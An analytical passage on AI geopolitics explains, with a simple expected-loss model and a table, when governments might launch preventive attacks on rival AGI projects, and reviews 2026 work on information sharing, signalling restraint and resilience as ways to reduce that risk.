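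Clear information can also prompt an attack by showing a frightened government that its fears are justified. Suppose attacking a rival's project would certainly stop it but would do the government 10 units of harm, while a successful bid for dominance would do it L units. Attacking then does less expected harm than waiting if the probability that the project is a real bid for dominance exceeds 10/L. If one suspicious project in ten is real, a government that can't tell which ones are real has reason to attack only when L exceeds 100, but once it knows that a project is real, any L above 10 is enough.

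| Loss if the rival succeeds (L) | Attack pays above | If the government can't tell which projects are real | If it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | It attacks none | It attacks one in ten |
| 200 | 5% | It attacks all of them | It attacks one in ten |

When leaders fear a moderate loss, they don't attack if they are uncertain about a rival's project, whereas clear information leads to some attacks. When they fear an enormous loss, uncertainty leads them to attack nine harmless projects for every real bid for dominance, and clear information prevents those nine attacks. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest where leaders are most afraid. Clear information about a real bid leads to an attack only if the bid goes ahead, and a state that knows it can't hide a bid may not make one.

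Knowing a rival's progress can increase risk even if neither state attacks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause. In the model, knowing too much about the rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely because the states spend less on safety. A state that sees it is only slightly behind is tempted to neglect safety to catch up. This supports withholding some information, such as exact test scores, while sharing evidence of how carefully each side controls its models.

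Governments also need to know what a rival would do with a decisive advantage in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a game in which one state is about to gain such an advantage and the other must choose whether to attack first. The second state doesn't know whether the first would abuse its power, so the first tries to signal that it wouldn't. Proving how good its models are would make matters worse. A more reassuring signal would be to ensure that it would be worse off if it later abused its power, for instance by giving other countries control over some of the chips it would need.

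Governments would also be less tempted to attack if falling behind were less frightening. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps, argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. In the example, cutting the feared loss from 200 points to 50 would raise the threshold for attacking from 5 percent to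 20 percent, so the government would no longer attack on suspicion alone. It could build much of this resilience at home, without knowing exactly how far the rival had got.
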